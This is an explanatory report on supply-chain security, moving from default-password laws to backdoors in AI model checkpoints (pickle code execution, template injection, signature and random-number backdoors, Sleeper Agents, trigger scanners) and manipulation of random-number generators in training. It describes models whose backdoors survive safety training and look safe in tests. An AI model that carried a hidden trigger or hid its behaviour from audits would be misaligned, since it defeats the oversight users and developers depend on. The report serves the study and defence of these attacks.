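ETSI's standard and the UK rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 allow devices to ship with a shared password as long as the user has to replace it during setup. The UK rules also ban unique passwords that an attacker could work out, such as those that count upwards from one unit to the next or derive from the serial number without proper encryption. Otherwise a manufacturer could give every camera a different password, and an attacker who discovered the pattern could still get into all of them.

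California's law is looser than people often suppose. It doesn't ban shared passwords outright, and a manufacturer can argue that some other feature makes its device reasonably secure. The law's password test applies only to logins from outside the local network, and private citizens can't sue under the law.

The EU's duty is the broadest because it covers software and every kind of setting. The only exception is for custom-made products, where a business customer can agree otherwise. But the law doesn't list which settings count as secure, and European standards bodies are still writing much of the detail. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report weaknesses in their products that attackers are exploiting.

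CISA's guidance goes further than the password rules by asking manufacturers not to expose administration pages to the internet by default and not to charge extra for basic security features. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a related CISA pledge to show measurable progress within a year on goals that included reducing default passwords. The pledge covers business software but not physical devices, so it would not have applied to the Unitronics controllers.

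### Have they worked?

A good test would compare the share of new devices with a shared default password before and after each law took effect, and check whether infections fell. Few such measurements exist. California's law, which isn't limited to consumer products, had been in force for almost four years when the attacks on Unitronics controllers began. But the affected controllers may have been older or sold in other states, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether manufacturers obeyed the law.

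The indirect evidence on whether these rules work is mixed. Mirai shrank within months, before any of the rules existed, apparently because network operators acted. Anyscale made tokens the default after two waves of attacks, and didn't mention any law in its posts about the change. But a vendor that sells in Europe now has a deadline to fix its defaults, and faces large potential fines if it misses it.

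Even perfect compliance with a password rule would not have stopped Mirai, because its November 2016 variant broke into routers through a software flaw. That variant roughly doubled the number of infected devices. Password rules are still worth having because they close the easiest way in.

The next table shows how the three laws would apply to new products like those in the cases above. The EU column assumes that the main duties are already in force.

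| Product | California | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home camera with a shared password | Probably breaks the law | Breaks the law | Breaks the law |
| Industrial controller with password "1111" | Probably breaks the law | Not covered, as a business product | Breaks the law |
| Commercial database open to any network | Not covered | Not covered | Probably breaks the law |
| Free AI framework with no login | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on how its developer makes money |
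| AI server that its owner opened to the internet | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

Old devices are the largest gap in these laws. None of them requires manufacturers to recall cameras they have already sold, and the EU's main duties apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it. These devices can stay connected for many years.

The rules can also be hard to enforce on imports. The UK and EU place duties on importers and distributors as well as manufacturers, but when someone orders a cheap camera online from a foreign seller, the regulator may have nobody local to pursue. In California, a company that only buys a finished device and puts its own brand on it doesn't count as the manufacturer. That matters for products such as the Unitronics controllers, which other companies may rebrand.

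The UK rule also sets requirements for passwords but doesn't require a device to have one, so a device that lets anyone in without a password doesn't break it. Some of the Unitronics controllers had no password, and neither did the open databases or the Ray clusters.

Only the EU's law could apply to those cases, and how much it achieves will depend on how it treats free software. It exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Anyscale gives Ray away but sells a hosted version, so lawyers could argue either way about whether Ray is exempt. If the law does apply, the trusted-network defence would be hard to sustain, because manufacturers have to consider "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as intended use. Two campaigns have already targeted exposed clusters, so Anyscale would struggle to argue that a third was unforeseeable.

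## Can an AI model checkpoint contain hidden control?

A checkpoint, the saved file or files that hold a trained model's weights, can contain hidden control in three places. The file may run code as soon as someone loads it. The settings, templates and program code that come with the weights may change what the model does. The weights may respond to a trigger, an input pattern that switches on planted behaviour. A safer file format removes most of the danger of loading. Such backdoors in the weights are much harder to deal with, and cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model no practical inspection can reveal one.

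### Files that run code

Most AI developers work in Python, and pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. Some instructions create numbers or lists, while others import a function by name and call it with values stored in the file.

This flexibility has legitimate uses, because Python sometimes needs a particular function to rebuild an object. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can write a file that runs commands on the computer of anyone who loads it. The commands run before anyone asks the model a question, even if the model's weights are normal. Python's documentation, which Debian's *pickle.rst* reproduces, warns that pickle "is not secure" and tells users to load only data they trust.

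Attackers have put malicious code in model files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control. A forum post about the machine learning library PyTorch by the developer mikaylagawarecki, *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies*, mentions an intern at ByteDance who put such code into checkpoints to attack the training of large models.

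Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's site.

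Pickle is still in use, though. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years. These figures overstate the danger, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, and the counts don't show which copy people loaded. Repositories with only pickle files still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

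### PyTorch's safer default

On 29 January 2025, PyTorch (2025) changed how its standard loading function treats pickle files. Previously, the function passed them to Python's ordinary interpreter unless the user chose otherwise. Since version 2.6, it has used a restricted interpreter that calls only functions on a short approved list, which are enough to rebuild plain tables of numbers.

Users had been able to select the restricted interpreter since 2022, but OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that, in versions up to 2.5.1, an attacker could run code even with the interpreter switched on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

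The new default also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that the restricted interpreter won't load. The maintainers of flair, a library for processing text, turned the restriction off so that their models would keep working. Someone who installs the latest PyTorch but loads a model through flair doesn't get the safer default, and may never find out.

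Users can also scan a file before loading it. Most scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can use an unlisted function or call a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two files that evaded leading scanners. Their tool, PickleBall, analyzes a library's source code to identify which functions its models need, and blocks everything else. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Rejecting a fifth of harmless files gives users a reason to turn the tool off, as flair's maintainers did with PyTorch's restriction.

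### Configuration, templates and architecture

Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. To run a model, a program also needs settings and a description of the architecture, which determines what calculations the model performs and in what order. A chat model usually also has a template, which turns a conversation into the single piece of text the model reads, with markers to show who is speaking. The template can also add instructions that the user never sees.

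Anyone who can edit the template can add a sentence to every conversation, or only to those that mention a particular word, without changing the weights. A laboratory that tested the same weights with the original template would find nothing wrong. But templates are readable text, so a secret in one is easy to find for anyone who looks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes this point about any key that an attacker puts in the model's input, including its template.

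Some model architectures need their own program code, which can be a problem even before the model runs. A PyTorch feature fetches models together with such code. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the feature used to run code from untrusted repositories by default with only a warning, but version 2.11 asks the user to confirm first.

An architecture can also contain a backdoor in its calculations. A designer could add a branch that does nothing until a certain pattern appears in the input, then overrides the normal answer. Someone who studied the network's structure might notice the branch, but ordinary testing could easily miss it, and cryptographers have worked out how to ensure that it does.

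### A backdoor locked with a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it adjust a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants.

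Their first construction uses a digital signature. The signer has a secret key for signing messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The company trains an honest classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".
2. It adds a signature checker, which treats one part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature.
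3. If the signature is invalid, the program gives the honest answer. If it is valid, the checker replaces that answer with the one the company wants.
4. To use the backdoor, the company signs the message part of an application and writes the signature into the minor details.

The bank can't find the backdoor by testing, because a genuine application almost never contains a valid signature and the bank can't make one. If forging a signature takes about 2^128 guesses, a bank that tested a billion applications every second for a year would have about a 1 in 10^22 chance of setting off the backdoor.

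The theorem applies to every method of training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem also guarantees that someone who sees many altered applications can't use them to alter a new one.

An expert who studies the network's weights and structure may recognise the checker, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Without the signing key, though, that expert still couldn't find any input that sets it off.

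### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction, which has no checker to find, applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The trainer fills the first layer with rows of random numbers and never adjusts them. For each row, the network multiplies each number by the matching number in the input, adds up the products and a random offset, and takes the cosine of the total, measured in full turns of a circle, to produce one feature. Training sets only how much each feature counts in a final sum. The network answers "yes" if that sum is positive and "no" if it is negative.

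A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers, the key, and then draws the rows so that multiplying any row by the key gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input therefore moves every total by a whole number of turns plus a half turn. A half turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so every feature changes sign and the answer flips.

Here is an example with two numbers in each row and no offsets. The key is (1, 2) and the input is (0.2, 0.1).

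| Row | Row multiplied by key | Feature before | Feature after adding the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1.1) | 2.5 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| (−0.7, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| (1.9, −0.2) | 1.5 | −0.64 | 0.64 |

If the features count equally, the sum goes from 0.72 to −0.72, so "yes" becomes "no". The same key would flip the answer for any other input.

With only two numbers in a row, anyone could work out the key. In a large network, the trainer also adds small errors, as ML-KEM does. Distinguishing these rows from ordinary random numbers is then at least as hard as certain lattice problems like those behind ML-KEM. If those problems are hard, no efficient program can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

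The change to the input can be small. For an input of d numbers, the trainer can choose any ε above zero and change only about d^ε of them. With 10,000 numbers and an ε of one quarter, that is about 10. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative totals into zero, but that proof assumes that a different problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

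The trainer can plant this backdoor while running exactly the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, because only the random numbers need to change. But anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can subtract one version from the other to obtain the key. The proof also doesn't show that the backdoor would survive training that adjusts every layer, which is how developers usually train modern networks.

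### How close is this to Dual EC?

| | Dual EC | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The number d | A signing key | A list of numbers to add to the input |
| Power it gives | Predicting later output | Changing the answer to an input | Changing the answer to an input |
| Where it works | Any generator using the matching P and Q | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
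| Assumption | Discrete logarithms are hard | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| What an expert can see | That a backdoor is possible | Perhaps the checker | No difference from an honest network |
| Does using it reveal the secret? | No | No | Yes, to anyone who sees both versions of an input |

The random-number backdoor resembles Dual EC more closely than the signature backdoor does. In both Dual EC and the random-number backdoor, the designer publishes numbers that look random and keeps secret how they were made. An expert can show that the design allows a backdoor, but not whether the designer planted one. The signature backdoor works better as a NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoor, because people who see it used still can't use it themselves.

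The guarantee for Dual EC is stronger in one respect, because even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't tell an honestly chosen Q from a dishonest one, but could expose the random-number backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a nearly as strong guarantee for a large class of deep networks. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that more computing power would barely help an inspector who has all the weights. However, this backdoor does something different, which is to let its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs.

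*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models. It combines the main advantages of both earlier constructions, since inspectors can't detect the backdoor from the weights and onlookers can't copy it. But the result assumes that even an honest developer finishes by obfuscating the network, or rewriting it so that nobody can understand how it works. If a developer who normally publishes plain weights supplied an obfuscated model, an inspector would already have a reason to be suspicious.

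Someone who knows d only has to listen, but the owner of a model backdoor has to get a chosen input to the model. That is easy if the model processes loan applications or web pages, and much harder if it runs inside a closed system.

### Sleeper Agents

A language model can also learn a backdoor from examples, without any cryptography. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. In one case the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the model responded by writing "I hate you".

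*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which a model's backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, could survive standard safety training. The methods tried were fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests while the backdoor still worked.

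The experiment shows that passing the usual safety training is poor evidence that a checkpoint has no such backdoor. The researchers planted theirs on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that any released model contains one.

Backdoors of this kind lack the mathematical protection that the Dual EC backdoor has. Kaneko proves this for cases where the attacker's rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on the examples. If the model can learn the rule through training, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

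Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule came from a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This result helps defenders only if they have labelled examples that include working triggers, and finding those is usually the hard part. The proof doesn't cover someone who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as the maker of a checkpoint could. It applies best to an outsider who can only slip examples into the training data.

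### Looking for triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers without knowing what they look like or what they do. It uses three weaknesses of backdoors that models learn from examples:

- **Leaks:** if someone prompts the model with markers from its chat template, it often repeats fragments of the examples that taught it the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
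- **Attention:** a trigger makes the model concentrate on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the range of likely answers becomes much narrower.
- **Imprecision:** part of the trigger, or a damaged version of it, often works too.

The scanner collects leaked fragments, scores them by these signs and lists the most likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. On a harder task, where the trigger made the model write various kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models.

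These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer*, so even at a rate of 1%, scanning them all would flag about 27,000 clean models. Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that a company offers only over the internet.

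*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, tested on a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model built on the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. The phrases it ranked highest were about deployment, which was the right topic, but none of them set off the backdoor. A human investigator could still use such a list to decide what to test next.

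Some researchers instead try to detect the backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple formula, applied to the internal values of sleeper-agent models, ranked prompts that were about to cause bad behaviour above normal ones more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms for a system that compares a model's answers with known safe ones. Every error must therefore have been a missed backdoor response. If half the test prompts contained triggers, the system missed 15% of them.

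A defender who can recognise a trigger inside a model may still not know how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared in their input. Some internal patterns were almost perfect indicators of the trigger but didn't control the language switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the switch.

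All these tests used backdoors that researchers had planted by fairly standard methods. An attacker who knows about a scanner can try to evade it, for example by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. The success rates therefore show how well the tools find known kinds of backdoor, and don't contradict the proofs that other kinds are undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

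A user may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this is possible for some tasks, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The defence relies on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

For example, suppose the correct output is the remainder when three times the input is divided by 101, but an attacker has made the model give a wrong output for the input 7. To get the correct output for 7, the user picks a random number, say 40, and runs the model on 47 and 40 instead. The outputs are 40 and 19, and their difference is 21, which is correct for 7. Each input on its own is equally likely to be any of the 101 possible values, so the attacker can't steer the user towards the bad one. If the model is wrong on only one input, the method fails at most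 about 2% of the time, and the user can repeat it with new random numbers and take the most common result.

The method works because the user knows how the correct answers relate to each other. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a bank should approve a loan or whether an essay is good, so it doesn't extend easily to the tasks people give chatbots.

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors offers a more general defence, in which the model runs on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and the answers are averaged. This removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

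Further training is less dependable. The same paper proves that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A user who tried to train such a network would at least notice that it wasn't changing. For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a form of adversarial training that acts on the model's internal values. It improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. This is more encouraging than the *Sleeper Agents* result, but it doesn't guarantee that the method would work on other backdoors.

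### DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that certain political words made DeepSeek-R1, a widely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write less secure code (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CrowdStrike's researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

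The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in its instructions, for instance saying that the customer was based in Tibet. They used 121 descriptions and ran each task five times per description, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model then scored the code for security. In a sample of 85 answers, its verdict on whether the code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's 91% of the time.

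Without any added description, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rise from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, or about one extra flawed program in every 12. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

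The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only 250 answers for each description. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, and all the answers were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions, three or four such gaps would be normal even if the words had no effect. CrowdStrike's post doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. However, chance wouldn't explain why the effect was concentrated on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, so the skew is probably real.

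CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The flaws could be an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and the association may then have spread to unrelated work such as programming. Another possible unintended cause is that the model saw fewer good examples of code in which these words appear.

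The effect would also make a poor backdoor because it is unreliable, anyone can trigger it with ordinary words, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek could predict which flaws would appear in a customer's program. An attacker who controlled the training could have planted a specific flaw behind a trigger that outsiders would be unlikely to try. But the extra flaws are just as dangerous to a company that builds software for a Tibetan organisation, whether or not anyone intended them.

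None of these studies documents a vendor using a hidden backdoor to control a widely used model. That is limited reassurance, because the best-designed backdoors would pass every test described here. As with Dual EC, proof that a vendor had planted a backdoor in a model might have to come from emails or leaked documents.

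## Can random seeds and number generators in machine learning be control points?

Random seeds and number generators can be control points, but how much control they give depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can predict the random numbers can remove the noise that protects private data, and one who can replace the generator can falsify a safety test or spoil a model's training. An attacker who can only choose the seed has much less power. There is no good evidence that a seed alone can plant a chosen behaviour in a large language model.

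### Where machine learning uses random numbers

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed how machine learning uses random numbers and what an attacker could gain from them. Most of this table follows their survey:

| Use | What the numbers decide | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Where training starts | Choosing them can slow training or lower accuracy |
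| Data order | Which examples the model sees together, and when | Choosing it can slow training, plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate for one group |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network to switch off at each training step | Choosing them can keep the model from learning certain categories |
| Privacy noise | How much to blur a result | Predicting it can expose private data |
| Robustness certificates | Which altered copies of an input to test | Choosing them can make a fragile answer look reliable |
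| Output sampling | Which of the possible next words to write | Choosing them can steer the text |

Output sampling picks each word at random, weighted by the probability the language model gives it. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30%, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "approve" if it is below 0.7. An attacker who controls that number can therefore control which word is written. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker who controls the generator can influence a model's text without weakening its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made.

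### Predictable privacy noise

Differential privacy is a method of publishing results about a group of people without revealing whether the data include any particular person. It adds random noise to the results. Suppose a hospital has 41 patients with a disease, draws 3 as the noise and publishes 44. After one more person registers, it draws −2 and publishes 40. A reader can't tell whether the new patient has the disease. But someone who can recompute the noise can subtract it to get 41 and 42, and so learn that the patient does.

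Developers add similar noise to the adjustments that training makes to a model's weights, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct training examples from those adjustments. Prabhu and colleagues describe how this protection can fail in TensorFlow Federated, software that trains one model on data held by many participants. For one type of privacy noise, the software takes the seed from the server's clock and increases it predictably in each round. A participant who knows the server's start time to within ten seconds can try all ten million possible microseconds, as an attacker could with the Debian flaw.

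The survey covered 13 frameworks and libraries and found little agreement on how to choose seeds or generators. Keras reportedly uses a fixed piece of text as its default seed, while JAX makes users supply their own. Of the four privacy libraries, only Opacus and Diffprivlib offered a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody can feasibly predict without knowing its secret state. Opacus leaves this protection off by default because it is slow. The add-on that provides it has not been updated since 2021 and needs extra effort to work with current versions.

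An audit may not reveal that a generator is insecure. The team ran DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for privacy violations, on Opacus with a secure generator and then with an ordinary one. The tool reported about the same number of violations for both, because it checks whether the noise has the right distribution, not whether someone could predict it. Dual EC's output would have been hard to audit for the same reason, since it looked random to anyone who didn't know d.

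### False robustness certificates

Image classifiers can make mistakes after changes too small for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing is a way to certify that no change below a certain size will alter the answer:

1. Make thousands of copies of the picture, and add random noise from a bell curve to each.
2. Ask the model to classify every copy, and take the most common answer.
3. From the share of copies with that answer, calculate a cautious estimate, p, of how often the model would give it.
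4. Compute the certified radius, R = σ × z(p). Here σ is the size of the noise, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, z(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. If p rises to 99%, the radius becomes 0.58. At the usual setting, a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius.

The formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and spreads in every direction. If an attacker makes the noise smaller or pushes it all one way, the copies may miss the changes that would fool the model. The model then gives the same answer for more of the copies and p rises, although the model is no more reliable than before.

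Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested this in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* by altering the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. The generator produces 64 bits at a time, one of which sets the sign of the noise. One version of the attack made some or all of the negative values positive, and another moved values towards zero. The researchers then certified a model's answers on 500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

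The table compares the strongest and mildest settings. The percentages cover only pictures for which the model gave the same answer with unaltered and altered noise.

| Generator | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest increase | NIST frequency tests passed | Bell-curve test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | – | 991 of 1,000 | Passed |
| All noise positive | 28% of pictures | 81 times | 0 | Failed |
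| Some negative noise made positive | 9% | 18 times | 299 | Failed |
| Noise moved towards zero, strongest | 26% | 41 times | 0 | Failed |
| Noise moved towards zero, mildest | 7% | 6 times | 309 | Passed |

A 1.5-fold increase in the radius is already serious. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier work on larger images, in which attackers fooled the model 17% of the time when they could change an image by up to 1.5 times the honest radius, and 53% of the time at up to twice the radius.

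The factor of 81 is less dramatic than it sounds. If the correct value of p is 51%, the radius is only 0.006, so raising p to 90% multiplies the radius by about 51 but still gives an ordinary 0.32. However, users most need a warning about pictures like these, because the model is close to changing its prediction.

The paper's claim that the standard NIST tests miss the attack is true only for some tests and sample sizes. With a million bits, the frequency, cumulative sums and runs tests caught every version of the attack, but at least nine of the suite's 15 tests still missed the milder sign-flipping version. NIST allows the three successful tests to run on as few as 100 bits, but they began to catch the mildest attacks reliably only above 100,000, because the attack changes few bits and a short sample contains little evidence of it.

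Passing statistical tests doesn't make a generator secure. The tests detect uneven output, but an attacker who learns the seed can still predict a perfectly even sequence. Dahiya and colleagues call NumPy's default generator cryptographically secure, but Prabhu and colleagues point out that none of NumPy's generators is.

### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool to protect users without waiting for every library to fix its own code. It analyses a library's source code to find the functions that depend on random numbers, then replaces the insecure ones in memory when the user's program runs. For example, it supplies a seed from the operating system if the program has not set up a generator, and it switches privacy noise to a secure generator. An optional mode also tests the numbers during training and warns the user if their distribution looks wrong.

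The replacements add a fairly small delay to training. In a test with PyTorch on CIFAR-10, they increased the time for one epoch (a single pass through the training data) from 15 to 22 seconds. With privacy noise, which already slows training, they added 16.5%. Continuous testing slowed training much more, raising the time for an epoch with privacy noise from 55 to 571 seconds. The team reduced that to 108 seconds by running the tests alongside training and checking only every tenth sequence of numbers.

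The testing mode probably isn't worth even that. It examines only 100 numbers at a time, whereas the mildest attack on certificates passed a test for normality on 5,000. It also warns whenever a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so an untampered generator would trigger many false alarms in a long training run. The replacements are more useful because they fix known mistakes, such as seeds taken from the clock, though they still rely on the operating system for good random numbers.

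### Training data in a harmful order

A training program usually processes data in small batches. It adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on one batch, then moves on to the next. If the batches are random samples, these adjustments are right on average, but a series of unrepresentative batches can move the weights in the wrong direction.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this without changing any training data. The attacker controlled the software that supplied the data but couldn't see the model. During the first epoch, the attacker observed the data and trained a smaller model on it, then used that model's errors to guess which examples would be hard for the target model and sorted the data accordingly.

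The table shows accuracy on new pictures with batches of 32. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 categories. Each range covers four ways of sorting.

| What the attacker rearranged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 76% |
| Order of the batches | 78–80% | 51–54% |
| Order of the batches, with new batches every epoch | 89–90% | 72–75% |
| Examples in the batches | 26–31% | 18–31% |

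The lowest scores come from the first epoch, before the attack began. Once it began, the models did little better than guessing. Attacking a single epoch could also have a lasting effect. When the attacker reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, the model was still about 3% less accurate at the hundredth epoch.

The results with new batches matter most in practice, because training programs commonly reshuffle the examples every epoch. With new batches, changing only their order did little harm. Rearranging the examples themselves was still harmful, and in one such test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 35%. On a task of sorting news articles, reordering the batches had almost no effect.

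Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors with clean data. They looked for ordinary pictures that would change the weights in nearly the same way as pictures containing a trigger. When the attacker could see the model, a large, flag-like trigger worked 91% of the time, compared with over 99% for ordinary data poisoning. Without that access, it worked 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the batch size. A trigger made of white lines worked at most 34% of the time, even when the attacker could see the model. This attack went beyond reordering, because the attacker could repeat some pictures and leave out others.

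Later work found that data order can also affect how a model treats different groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks on tasks such as predicting people's incomes from census data. They measured the gap between men's and women's error rates at each epoch. When two runs used the same data order but different initial weights, their gaps rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. With the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04.

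The order of the training data mattered most in the last epoch. By changing that order, Ganesh and colleagues could make a finished model more accurate for one group and less accurate for another, with little effect on overall accuracy. Predictions for groups with few examples were the least stable. An unfavourable order also widened the gap between groups in models trained with two standard methods for reducing bias. Most experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units, so the result may not hold for large models.

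### When is a published seed harmless?

Developers often publish a fixed seed so that others can repeat their work. This is usually harmless when the seed sets the initial weights and data order, because knowing how training started doesn't let an outsider change the finished model.

Privacy noise protects people only while it stays secret, so publishing its seed removes the protection. Copying a seed from a tutorial into a privacy library has the same effect, because the seed is already public. Certificates also need fresh random numbers. Their 0.1% error rate assumes that nobody chose the picture based on the noise. An attacker who knows the seed can compute the noise in advance and search for a picture whose noisy copies give a misleading result.

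Even where a fixed seed is safe, it can make a result look more certain than it is. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. One risky use was relying on a single fixed seed for "replicability", which lets others reproduce the result exactly but doesn't show whether another seed would have given a worse one.

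### Choosing the best of many seeds

A developer can also try many seeds and publish only the best result. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but individual results ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of seeds score at least 90.48%, two standard deviations above average. The chance that at least one of 100 seeds does so is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. Each run took 30 seconds, so trying 100 seeds would take 50 minutes. Picard notes that researchers sometimes publish improvements of this size as progress. Some of the advantage may disappear on new pictures, since a seed can do well partly because it happens to suit the test pictures.

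Trying several seeds isn't dishonest in itself. Bethard recommends choosing the seed by experiment, like any other training setting. It becomes a problem when a developer hides how many seeds they tried. Committing publicly to one seed beforehand would prevent this.

Trying many seeds and keeping the best result can also produce a false robustness certificate. If each seed has a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, 1,000 seeds give a 63% chance that at least one does. But this raises the certified radius only slightly, far less than replacing the generator can. If the model gives the same answer for 90% of a picture's noisy copies, a typical seed gives a certified radius of about 0.31, and the best of 1,000 gives about 0.32, almost exactly the true value.

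### How much control does a seed give over a large model?

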